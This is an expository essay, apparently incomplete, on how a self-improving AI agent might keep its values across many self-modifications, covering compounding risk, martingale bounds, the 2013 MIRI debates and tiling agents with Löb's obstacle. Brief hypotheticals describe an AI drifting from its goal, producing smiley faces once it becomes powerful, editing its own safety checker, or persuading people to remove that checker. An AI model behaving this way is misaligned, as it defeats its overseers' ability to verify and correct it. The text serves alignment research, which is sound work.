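# Logical proof and martingale methods as guarantees that a self-improving agent keeps its values

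## The problem of keeping values through many self-modifications

A self-improving agent is a program that can rewrite its own code to pursue its goal better. It may do this many times, perhaps millions, and the final version may no longer pursue the goal its designers gave it. This risk is much smaller with a single rewrite. Logic and probability theory both offer ways to guard against it. In the logical approach, each version of the agent proves that the next version is safe before handing over control. The probabilistic approach uses martingales and related processes, which are random quantities whose average change follows a simple rule. That rule makes it possible to bound the chance that anything ever goes wrong.

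### Self-modification as the building of a successor

An agent that changes its own program is in effect building a successor and handing over to it. Self-modification and building a separate machine can be treated as the same problem, because whether the handover is wise doesn't depend on whether the successor runs on the same hardware or overwrites its maker's program. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why the handover matters. If a system becomes far more intelligent than people by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends on how well the original agent reasoned about its successors.

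Some coding agents already work this way on a small scale. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that edit their own codebases, producing a tree of self-modifications. The usual method extends the branches that score best on software engineering benchmarks. These scores measure how well the modified agent writes code, but tell us little about anything else that changed.

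When MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced an early paper on the subject in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), his readers argued over which internal changes count as self-modification. A pocket calculator changes its memory at every key press, but its rules stay fixed. A universal computer also has fixed rules, yet it can run any program, so whether a change counts as self-modification depends on the level at which one describes the machine. For a guarantee about values, the changes that matter are those that can alter what the agent goes on to pursue.

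### What it would mean for values to persist

The agent's goal is the most obvious thing to preserve. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the task as building an agent that rationally pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and with very high probability still pursues the same goal afterwards.

An agent can keep the wording of its goal through many self-modifications and still lose the meaning. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a goal about the amount of diamond in the world, with diamond defined as a particular structure of atoms. Suppose a later version of the agent replaces its atomic model of physics with a quantum one. The definition is unchanged, but the agent now needs some way to find atoms in a model that may not contain them as basic objects. One of Yudkowsky's readers ran into the same problem with a design that fixed the goal in an unchangeable decision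 algorithm and let only the beliefs vary, because the goal made sense only in terms of certain beliefs. An agent could also store a goal without acting on it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes preserving a detailed specification of values from competently pursuing those values over millions of years.

One could instead require that the agent's behaviour stay the same. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this exact using an agent's effective policy, which is its outward behaviour with all the self-modification taken out. In their example, a robot rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron. Its effective policy is that of a robot that only pretends to solder, in a way no observer could detect, and then acts just as the rewired robot would. Two agents with the same effective policy do the same thing in every situation.

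This standard is too strict for self-improvement, since a better chess player must at some point play a different move. It is also impossible to check when the successor is more capable than the agent, because an agent that could work out in advance everything its successor would do would already be as capable. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent therefore has to reason about general properties of its successor's conduct, such as whether it avoids harming people, without knowing the individual actions.

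The weakest requirement is that no catastrophe occurs, which an agent could meet even if its preferences changed in harmless ways. Yudkowsky's aim is that no rewrite should add a substantial risk of catastrophe that is independent of how earlier rewrites went. This leads to the idea of a lasting guarantee, a bound on the probability of ever failing that does not grow with the number of self-modifications. The definition does not specify what counts as failure, which could be a lost goal, forbidden conduct or catastrophe.

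A definition based on failures at single steps can miss gradual change. Suppose each version keeps 99.9999% of what the previous version cared about, by some measure of overlap, and nobody would call so small a loss a failure. If the losses compound, about 37% of the original values remain after a million steps. Detecting this kind of drift requires comparing each successor with the original agent as well as with its immediate predecessor.

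Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents by default have an incentive to preserve their own preferences, even where these conflict with what the programmers intended. A self-improving agent would therefore probably try to pass its goal on intact, but it could still fail by making a mistake in the new code. Preserving the goal is also only worthwhile if the goal was good, because a perfect guarantee would preserve the designers' errors too.

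Another difficulty is that a system that can edit everything can also edit the test of whether it is still the same system, whether that test uses its behaviour, causal history or hardware. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that the part of a system doing the modifying must itself stay unmodified, at least during the change. Similarly, a chain of proofs needs fixed axioms, and a bound on risk needs a measure of risk that the agent cannot quietly redefine.

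### How small risks accumulate

Suppose that each self-modification goes wrong with probability p, and that success at earlier steps does nothing to change this chance. Failures of this kind are independent. The agent survives one step with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p)², and n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n steps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

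When p is small, the chance of some failure depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 10⁹ steps, the product is 1 and the chance is about 63%. To reduce it to about 1% over the same number of steps, p has to be near 10⁻¹¹.

| Chance of failure per step | After 1,000 steps | After 1 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
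| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The figure of a billion self-modifications comes from a 2013 dispute between Yudkowsky and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt over whether the guarantee has to come from logic. A program that made one small edit per second would reach a billion in about 32 years, and one that made a thousand per second would take less than twelve days.

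Testing alone could not establish a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹. To be 95% confident that a rate lies below p, a tester needs roughly 3/p independent trials without a failure, which here means 300 billion trials to support one billion modifications. The trials would also have to resemble the modifications still to come. Even then, the assurance would cover only a limited number of modifications. At the same rate, the chance of at least one failure reaches 99.995% over a trillion modifications, and for any fixed rate above zero it approaches 100% as modifications accumulate.

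### Three ways to stop the accumulation

The formula relies on independence. Without that assumption one can still write the chance of surviving n steps as a product,

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

where qₖ is the chance of failing at step k given that every earlier step went well. As n grows, this product stays above some positive number exactly when no single q equals 1 and all the q's together have a finite sum. A lasting guarantee therefore needs these conditional chances to die away, and there are three broad reasons why they might.

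The safety of every self-modification may depend on the same premises. Suppose every successor is certain to be safe if these premises are true, and an engineer is 99% sure that they are. The total chance of failure is then at most 1%, whether the agent modifies itself once or a billion times, because the only uncertainty is whether the premises are true.

An agent's total risk of losing its values can also stay small over endless self-modifications if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to a little over 0.011, so the agent's total chance of failure is at most about 1.1%. If the risk at step k is instead 0.01/k, it tends to zero, but the sum grows without limit. With independent failures,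 the total chance of failure reaches about 19% after a billion steps and keeps rising towards 100%. A risk of 0.006/k² at step k keeps the sum below 0.01 forever, but by the billionth step the agent must keep its risk to 6 × 10⁻²¹. A designer who fixes the total risk in advance and divides it among the steps in this way is using an error budget.

The remaining possibility is that the risks depend on one another. For example, the original design might have a 1% chance of containing a flaw that spoils every later step, with no other source of failure. Each step then has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance of any failure in a thousand steps is also 1%, because the steps all fail together. If the risks were independent, at least one failure would be almost certain. Supermartingales describe a looser form of dependence, in which the agent's exposure to risk can rise or fall at each step and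 every possible rise is offset by a possible fall.

### Axioms, proofs and soundness

Formal proof is the standard way to make each step certain given shared premises. An axiom is a statement that a logical system starts from. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Since the rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their meaning, a fairly simple program can check a proof line by line.

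A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system might have an axiom that a certain chip's memory never corrupts a bit. The system may well be consistent, since nothing else in it need contradict the axiom. But if the chip has occasional memory faults, the system will certify programs that later fail.

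If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky had this property in mind when he wrote that proofs are as strong as their axioms. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) illustrates the dependence on assumptions with the encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that an attacker could reverse the encryption only if they could factor a certain large number. People therefore called the system "provably secure", but its security depends on the assumption that factoring such numbers is hard.

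An agent that approves a successor and intends to rely on its proofs needs reason to think the successor's system is sound. This is difficult because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a consistent system can prove about its own soundness.

### Martingales and Ville's inequality

A gambler who has £100 and bets £10 on a fair coin will have either £110 or £90 after the toss, with equal chances, so the expected holding is still £100. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The gambler's wealth is a martingale as long as every bet is fair, even if the gambler doubles the stake after a loss or sits out a round, because the expected value is calculated given those past results.

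Now move the gambler to a roulette wheel with a single zero. A bet on red wins on 18 numbers out of 37, so a £10 bet loses about 27p on average. The gambler's wealth has become a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is at most its present value. In symbols, with Xₜ for the value at step t:

E[Xₜ₊₁ | everything up to step t] ≤ Xₜ

The casino's takings from this gambler form a submartingale, whose expected next value is at least its present value. The names seem backwards, since a supermartingale tends to fall. It may help to remember that a supermartingale's present value is at or above its expected next value. A martingale satisfies both definitions.

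Ville's inequality, proved by the French mathematician Jean Ville, makes supermartingales useful for long runs. If a supermartingale starts at v and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches a level c is at most v/c. For example, a gambler who starts with £100, cannot borrow, and finds only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £1,000, however long they play and however they vary the stakes.

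The proof uses a gambler who stops as soon as the holding reaches c. Stopping cannot turn unfavourable bets into favourable ones, so the expected holding at any later time is still at most v. If q is the probability that the gambler has reached c by that time, the expected holding is at least q × c, because the holding is at least c in those cases and at least zero in all others. Hence q × c ≤ v, so q ≤ v/c. This bound does not depend on the length of the game, so it also covers play without end.

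The floor at zero matters. A gambler with unlimited credit who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin will reach £1,000 with probability 1, because the gambler can keep betting however large the debt gets. Without credit, many runs end at zero before reaching £1,000.

For a self-modifying agent, the tracked quantity from here on is a measure of risk instead of wealth. Low values are safe, failure means reaching some set level, and a supermartingale is a risk that does not rise in expectation. If the risk starts at 0.01 and failure means reaching 1, Ville's inequality caps the chance of ever failing at 1%. The agent can still accept a modification that moves the risk from 0.01 to either 0.015 or 0.005 with equal probability, because the average is unchanged. The condition forbids a modification that is certain to raise the risk even slightly, such as to 0.010000001, because a billion such increases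 would add 1 to the total.

Some writers track a quantity that is better when higher, such as an agent's quality or its share of resources, and treat zero as ruin. Their guarantees require this quantity to be a submartingale. If it has a ceiling, subtracting it from the ceiling gives a measure of risk that is a supermartingale, with the same bound on the chance of ruin.

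## The 2013 exchange over proofs and martingales

Steinhardt proposed supermartingales as an alternative to proof in the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which Yudkowsky posted in June 2013 on the discussion site LessWrong. The post announced a paper describing agents that approve their successors by formal proof. Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, found most of MIRI's picture of advanced AI reasonable, but thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since any program that learns is already changing itself. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its self-modifications safe, or could do so, and he expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more basic work on AI. He said he was not very confident of any of this.

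Yudkowsky replied that the idea was more general than theorem proving. He wanted a guarantee that would last through a billion successive self-modifications. Proof was an obvious place to start, but he suggested that even a solution that used no theorems "may have logic-like properties".

His post had also limited the claim to the early stages of self-improvement, when an agent is rewriting code on a computer chip that behaves almost deterministically, and to changes that could affect how the agent represents or interprets its goals. For these changes he rejected the evolutionary method of keeping whatever scores best on average over a set of test problems. A change can have an excellent average score and still be ruinous in a case that the tests left out.

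One reader questioned whether the risk had to be tiny at every step, since risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2%. Another asked how the risks could fall if they were independent. Independent risks can still differ from step to step, but something has to make them fall, and this series requires the agent to become ten times as reliable with each self-modification. By the tenth, its chance of error would have to be 10⁻¹¹. The second reader could imagine people or weaker AIs solving problems for the agent between modifications, but found the amount of help and the time required implausible.

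The reply was an analogy with the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and now grows much more dependably. An AI's pursuit of its goal might become steadier in the same way. Some self-improving systems probably do become steadier, but the analogy gives no reason to expect the risk to fall fast enough.

Steinhardt replied that he would first try a martingale, or more generally a supermartingale. It appealed to him because it correlates failures with one another, and so can bound the chance of failure over extremely long periods even if every step involves real randomness. He offered it as one way to get a lasting guarantee without mathematical logic. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, then asked which random quantity he had in mind.

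### Fallenstein's model

Benja Fallenstein, who later wrote MIRI's research agenda with Soares, used a thought experiment about the leader of an intergalactic civilisation that wants to survive forever. Let Xₜ be the share of the universe's resources that the civilisation controls at step t, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If the share ever falls to 0, the civilisation is finished and the share stays at 0. For an AI, Xₜ would be some measure of the agent's quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe.

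Suppose the leader finds a strategy under which the share never falls in expectation:

E[Xₜ₊₁ | everything known at step t] ≥ Xₜ

Applying this condition repeatedly shows that the expected share at any later step s is also at least Xₜ. Now Xₛ is 0 if the civilisation has come to ruin by step s, and at most 1 if it hasn't. Its expected value therefore cannot be greater than the chance of surviving to step s, and so

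P(Xₛ > 0 | everything known at step t) ≥ E[Xₛ | everything known at step t] ≥ Xₜ

This bound holds however late s is. Because ruin is permanent, the chance of surviving to step s can only go down as s increases, and it approaches the chance of never reaching 0, which is therefore also at least Xₜ. A civilisation that controls 99% of the universe and follows such a strategy has at least a 99% chance of never running out.

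The same reasoning covers the case where the quantity approaches zero without ever reaching it. With probability 1, a quantity of this kind converges to a limit. The expected limit is also at least Xₜ, so the chance that the limit is above zero is at least Xₜ.

Fallenstein called X a supermartingale, but Steinhardt pointed out that it is a submartingale. The supermartingale is 1 − X, which equals 0 for success and 1 for failure, and Ville's inequality gives the same bound for it.

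A random walk shows that the bound can be exact. An agent's quality starts at 0.99, and a fair coin is tossed at each self-modification. Heads raises the quality by 0.01 and tails lowers it by 0.01, until it reaches either 0 or 1, as it eventually must. Because every toss is fair, the expected final quality is still 0.99, so the walk ends at 1 with probability 0.99. The agent fails, by reaching 0, with probability exactly 1%. If the coin lands tails 51% of the time, the chance of failure rises to about 4%.

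The fair walk lasts only 99 tosses on average, far fewer than a billion self-modifications. It is this short because the walk is fair and has to stay between two limits. The variance of a fair process is the sum of its expected squared steps, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.99 can have a variance of at most 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Each step of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the variance, so the process can take at most 99 such steps on average. An agent making a billion fair steps of equal size would have to keep each one to about 0.000003. Steinhardt was right that the bound allows randomness at every step, but over a long run that randomness has to be very small or shrink toward zero.

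Fallenstein was not persuaded that the model helped, because it seemed mostly to restate the wish for a positive chance of never failing without explaining how to get one. This complaint can be made exact. For any agent, let Xₜ be the probability that it never fails, given everything that has happened up to step t. Xₜ always equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, so it is a martingale. Every agent with a 99% chance of never failing therefore has a martingale that starts at 0.99. Conversely, by Fallenstein's bound, every agent with such a martingale has at least a 99% chance of never failing. The method is useful only if a designer can find a quantity that can be calculated and checked one step at a time, without first knowing the agent's chance of eventual failure.

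### Steinhardt's potential function

Steinhardt agreed that martingales might in some sense just rephrase the problem, but thought the new phrasing useful because it suggests rules for how an agent should act. For instance, an agent might take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. He imagined a potential function, a single number that combines the risk to humanity with the agent's information about the world and about what people want. The agent would take an action only if it did not expect this number to increase.

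Suppose the potential is the sum of the present risk of catastrophe and a penalty for what the agent doesn't yet know, and a catastrophe sets the potential to 1. The potential starts at 0.01, with 0.002 for risk and 0.008 for ignorance. The agent may run an experiment that raises the risk by 0.001 if it expects the results to reduce the penalty by at least as much. Once it has nothing left to learn, it can't justify any further increase in risk. If it follows this rule, Ville's inequality limits the chance of catastrophe to 1%. These figures are illustrative, and Steinhardt gave no formula for either part of the potential.

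He did specify that the agent should calculate the expected change using probabilities that there is reason to believe are well calibrated, so that events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. If the agent instead underestimates the rise in risk by one part in a billion at each self-modification, it can pass its own test every time and still be almost certain to fail within a few billion steps. Showing that an agent's probabilities are accurate to one part in a billion seems no easier than showing that it fails less than once in a billion steps.

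Yudkowsky seconded Wei Dai's question. He could imagine proving that a successor's algorithms would try to pursue a goal given its beliefs, if it updated those beliefs by lawful rules, but he was struggling to extend this to approximate updates. He didn't know where to begin with martingales, or where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Testing could provide them only if the trials were independent and identically distributed, that is, separate draws from one unchanging source. Otherwise, he argued, every change of context would break the guarantee.

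### Testing and changes of context

MIRI (2014) published a conversation in which Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about this at more length. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. Yudkowsky said that he trusted statistical guarantees for exactly what they cover. If someone draws a thousand times from a barrel without a failure, and the draws are independent and identically distributed, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A figure of about this size comes from a simple argument. A single failure among 1,001 such draws is equally likely to fall in any position, so the chance that the first thousand succeed and the last one fails is at most 1 in 1,001. The argument fails if the last draw comes from a different barrel, which Yudkowsky said is the case when ten thousand trials in simulation are followed by one in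 the real world.

He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first, it can only do this by making people happy, and the programmers see it produce happiness ten thousand times. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiley faces and stops making anyone happy.

Steinhardt thought that such an AI would be extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei found it odd that anyone would give such a capable system such a brittle goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't cope with change would break down well before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood because they had only a record of its behaviour to go on.

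He also argued that experience corrects beliefs much better than it corrects values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon make predictions that fail, and the parts of it that still work correctly can detect the error. If a modification changes a tenth of its goal, the AI can't detect the change through failed predictions, even though the other nine tenths are intact. This weakens Steinhardt's reply considerably, because an agent that has survived many changes in the world has shown that it is competent but may have shown very little about whether it has kept its original goal.

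The objection from context is strongest against a risk estimate based on past trials. The supermartingale condition doesn't require independent steps or an unchanging source of data. Engineers can also calculate the expected change from a model of the disturbances a system will meet, and Steinhardt had already used supermartingales this way to verify partly random systems. The guarantee then depends on whether the model still holds in the new context, just as a proof depends on its premises. Yudkowsky's case for proof is therefore strongest inside a chip, where engineers work hard to keep the premises true. He himself said that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, fits transistors well and the outside world badly.

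In the same conversation he sketched a way to combine the two approaches. An agent would reason about the world with probabilities and use proofs only for its reasoning process. He doubted it could prove that each successor would reason almost ideally. It might still prove that it expected each self-modification to improve its reasoning without adding a new, independent chance of error. This expectation of improvement at every step is very close to the condition in Fallenstein's model. An agent could in principle prove that the expected quality never falls from one step to the next, and the martingale bound would then extend this to any number of steps. Finding a suitable measure of quality would still be difficult.

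### Choosing modifications that are easy to verify

Steinhardt and Fallenstein resumed the argument later in 2013, under a LessWrong post about the inefficiency of theoretical research. This time Steinhardt accepted that the agent would use proofs, but argued that it would not need new logic to do so.

He described a program that stores the state of the world in a list of numbers, stores its utility as another number, and uses a function called chooseAction to decide what to do. The program is considering a replacement, chooseAction2. Suppose its designers want to verify that, from some point on, the replacement will always produce higher utility than the original. For arbitrary functions this is probably undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could give the right answer in every case. But the program can choose a replacement for which the answer is easy to prove.

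In Steinhardt's example of an easy case, the agent divides all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. It draws an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. The resulting map is a finite automaton, and a computer can check every route through it. For a boiler, the groups might be cold, warm, hot and burst. Under a new controller, cold leads to warm, warm leads to cold or hot, and hot leads only to warm. No arrow leads to burst, so a boiler that starts cold never bursts. Some arrows may represent changes that would never happen, so the check can reject a safe controller, but it can accept an unsafe one only if an arrow is missing from the map.

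He conceded that this proof method is fairly weak, but said that similar techniques had been extraordinarily successful on quite complex systems. A designer who wanted a more general method could require a proof of safety with every proposed modification. This would exclude safe modifications that cannot be proved safe, but he did not consider that a serious loss.

Another commenter supported him with the example of a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also holds a puppy and a red button that kills it, and a safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot edit its own code, subject to the same veto, and it proposes to replace a slow sorting method with a faster one. Both methods always return the same sorted list, and the module would only have to confirm this. Much self-improvement might consist of changes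 like this, which speed up a program without altering its output. The robot could also propose a change to the safety module itself, which is much harder to judge.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from the same idea of requiring a proof with every modification, and that the problem was the number of generations, not undecidability. Engineers can inspect the first agent's design in detail, but they won't understand the design of the millionth, which will be built by a predecessor much cleverer than they are. They can trust it only on the general grounds that its predecessor builds only safe agents, because that predecessor also came from an agent that builds only safe agents, and so on back to the first. The first agent can't inspect the millionth agent's design in advance either, so it has to be able to reason in the same way. To do that, it must trust proofs it hasn't yet seen,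 in a system as strong as its own, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that trust.

Steinhardt had called this kind of reasoning naive and said that a proof system has to do actual work. Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt seemed to rely on the same reasoning himself. Steinhardt had proposed that an agent should accept only modifications with a proof of safety, which assumes that whatever the agent proves safe will be safe. The agent needs to make the same assumption about its successors.

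To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein asked what would happen if a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes, judging each by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with very different values or to give up because it couldn't become confident enough in each change. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence. Steinhardt didn't think this captured their main difference. He objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that every concrete example he could think of from his work on AI and verification pointed the other way. He essentially agreed when Fallenstein asked whether he expected some form of reasoning that was closer to human reasoning, free of the Löbian obstacle and still safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein thought such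 reasoning possible but not very likely, and doubted that researchers would come across it by accident.

Steinhardt's approach can cover a whole chain of successors if the checking program never changes. Every successor must contain an exact copy of the checker, which the checker can confirm by comparing code. Engineers who trust the checker can then trust agents they have never inspected. However, the agent can never improve the program that judges its improvements. The checker must also be able to recognise failure in designs nobody has yet imagined. A burst boiler is easy enough to recognise as a failure. Fallenstein's example was a descendant that runs on whole solar systems of computing hardware and must avoid simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. Nobody knows how to draw a map of states for that case. A fixed checker would also do little against an agent that persuaded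 people to remove it, a danger that Demski and colleagues mention alongside direct self-modification.

### Properties that a solution might share with logic

Yudkowsky did not say which logic-like properties he had in mind, and MIRI's critics disagreed about whether any would matter in practice. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. Four were its own technical advisers. An email gives their first names as Chris, Dario, Jacob and Paul, so Amodei and Steinhardt were probably among them. One reviewer understood MIRI to believe that robust reasoning would be "meaningfully analogous to logical reasoning", and that whatever prevents an agent from finding a proof would therefore also hinder practical reasoners.

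Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that this did not quite capture MIRI's thinking. He wrote that the systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, and that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it already had good mathematical tools for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7".

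The reviewer suspected that reasoners who used probabilities, and judged their own reliability by the kinds of evidence that people use, would not have these problems. Soares largely agreed, and noted that people trust themselves most of the time. Another reviewer argued that the problem would disappear because real agents rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Soares disagreed, saying that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and that the self-referential arguments that cause trouble in logic also apply outside it. A reviewer also suggested an agent that could improve its components separately, so long as each kept certain weak properties. Soares said MIRI had tried this and soon found that it did not help with self-trust.

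This claim is more modest than the one the reviewer attributed to MIRI, and it leaves open which features of logic a self-improving agent needs. The two exchanges and the later conversation suggest five features worth looking for in other methods.

The most important property of logical proof is that reliability doesn't decline as a chain of proofs gets longer. The equivalent for a method without proofs is a lasting guarantee, which will be only as reliable as its own assumptions.

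Logic is also monotonic, so adding axioms never overturns a theorem that follows from the existing ones. Probabilistic conclusions lack this property, since new evidence can make a likely statement unlikely. Yudkowsky warned that the formal results in the tiling paper depend on monotonicity and don't carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities. If an agent approves its tenth successor on probabilistic grounds, evidence found by the time of the ten-millionth might have led it to reject the tenth. A rival method's guarantee has to hold even when such evidence appears.

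A theorem applies to every case that satisfies its premises, including untested cases. Yudkowsky thought statistical testing lacked this generality. For a method that learns from data, one would need some reason to expect its guarantee to hold when the agent becomes more capable or enters a new environment.

Proofs are also easy to check, whatever their source. In the conversation with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky said that an agent needn't care what produced a proof, so long as the producer wasn't a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement. Steinhardt thought this was one extreme of a range, and that an agent could use a component it didn't understand even if the component offered less than a proof. A participant in the first thread wanted small changes to need only a little checking. Other methods can be judged by whether a simple, fixed procedure can test a modification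 without anyone having to trust whoever proposed it.

Fallenstein's chain of a million agents depends on trust in reasoning that nobody has seen yet. A mathematician who accepts that a proof system is sound accepts all its theorems, including those no one has proved yet. A self-improving agent needs similar confidence in its own later conclusions and those of its successors. Löb's theorem makes logic a poor model of this confidence, and an agent that proves no theorems might do better.

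## Tiling agents: successors approved by formal proof

Fallenstein's worry about the millionth agent grew out of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Its abstract describes decision systems that approve highly similar agents, "creating a repeating pattern", like identical tiles on a floor. A decision rule tiles if an agent that follows it will approve a successor that follows the same rule, which will approve another, and so on without end.

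### An agent that needs a proof before it acts

The agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It may take an action only after proving in T that G will hold if it does. If it finds no such proof, it falls back on a default that its designers chose because it is harmless.

For example, a water tank's controller might aim never to let the tank overflow. By default, it shuts the inlet valve permanently. Before opening the valve for ten minutes, it must prove from the water level and the width of the pipe that the tank has room.

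The controller now considers handing over to a faster replacement with the same goal, formal system and rule. Switching on the replacement is an action like any other, so the controller needs a proof that the tank will not overflow if it does this. It might reason as follows:

1. The replacement will either use the default or take some other action b.
2. If it uses the default, the tank will not overflow.
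3. If it takes action b, then T proves that the tank will not overflow if it takes b.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so in that case too the tank will not overflow.
5. Either way, the tank will not overflow.

The controller can establish the first three steps by reading the replacement's code. Step 4 assumes that T is sound. The designers made the same assumption when they judged the rule safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) want an agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that justified the agent itself.

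The controller can't avoid step 4 by checking the replacement's proof, because the replacement hasn't found it yet.

### Löb's theorem

For a single statement P, soundness means "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T can prove this sentence only if it can prove P. If P is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to "T is consistent", since a system that proves 0 = 1 proves everything. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

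The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Write □P for "T proves P". Any T with enough arithmetic satisfies three conditions:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because T can check a finite proof by calculation.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that □P implies □□P.

Suppose that T proves □P → P. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "□L → P". In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then P".

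1. T proves □L → □(□L → P), because L is equivalent to the part in brackets.
2. T also proves □L → □□L, by the last condition.
3. These two lines and the middle condition give □L → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
5. That last sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L, and by line 4 it proves P.

T can establish step 4 for an action b only if it can already prove that b is safe. To approve the replacement in advance, the controller would need such a proof for every action the replacement might take, including leaving the valve open all night. If step 4 were added to T as a new axiom, it would have to cover the enlarged system's own proofs, and by Löb's theorem that system could then prove every statement, true or false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

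However, an agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be an ordinary system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent can rewrite itself seven times before it has to stop at T₀.

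One could instead start at level 10¹⁰⁰, which takes only 101 digits to write. If T₀ is sound, so is every level above it, and no real agent would use up that many rewrites. A long enough counter therefore removes much of the practical difficulty. When it runs out, the agent loses permission to modify itself but does not become unsafe. Even so, each successor must reason in a weaker system than its parent, and an agent can never approve a successor at its own level, however well designed. Starting at an infinite level, above all the finite ones, doesn't help either. The agent can then pick any finite level for its successor, but the countdown from there is still finite.

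### Why the obstacle needs three demands at once

The controller has a problem because its designers want it to do three things at once: approve successors without predicting their individual actions, approve successors as strong as itself, and treat itself and its successors like any other object in the world. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the problem.

If the replacement could take only twenty actions, the controller could check each one and approve the replacement if all were safe. It would then rely on its own proofs, without needing to know that the replacement's proofs were true. This works for a thermostat, but the Vingean principle rules it out for a successor much cleverer than its maker. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares treat reliable reasoning about such successors as a research problem in its own right.

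The countdown works if the designers accept successors with weaker proof systems. But the rule then no longer tiles in the full sense, because the successor is not the same kind of agent as its parent.

Designers could also give the agent a special rule about itself. For example, a program might store each theorem it proves and later use it without checking whether its earlier self was reliable. Many formal models of agents include a similar exemption. Fallenstein and Soares mention AIXI, an idealised agent that assumes its future selves will maximise expected utility. But AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about. A real agent might copy itself to another machine, spread over many computers or rewrite the part that stores theorems, and it is unclear how a rule about "my own memory" would apply in these cases. An agent that reasons about its future self as it would about any other object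 doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of change, though it still needs a reason to trust that future self.

The obstacle affects standard logics of knowledge and belief as well as systems of arithmetic. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers base many of their models of agents on these logics. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the logics satisfy counterparts of the three conditions above. They also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs are consistent. Löb's argument therefore makes them inconsistent once their language allows sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

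### An endless descent and the procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair replaces the finite sequence of theories with an infinite one, now numbered upwards from T₀. Each theory consists of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus a soundness schema, a list of axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true (T₁ for T₀, T₂ for T₁, and so on).

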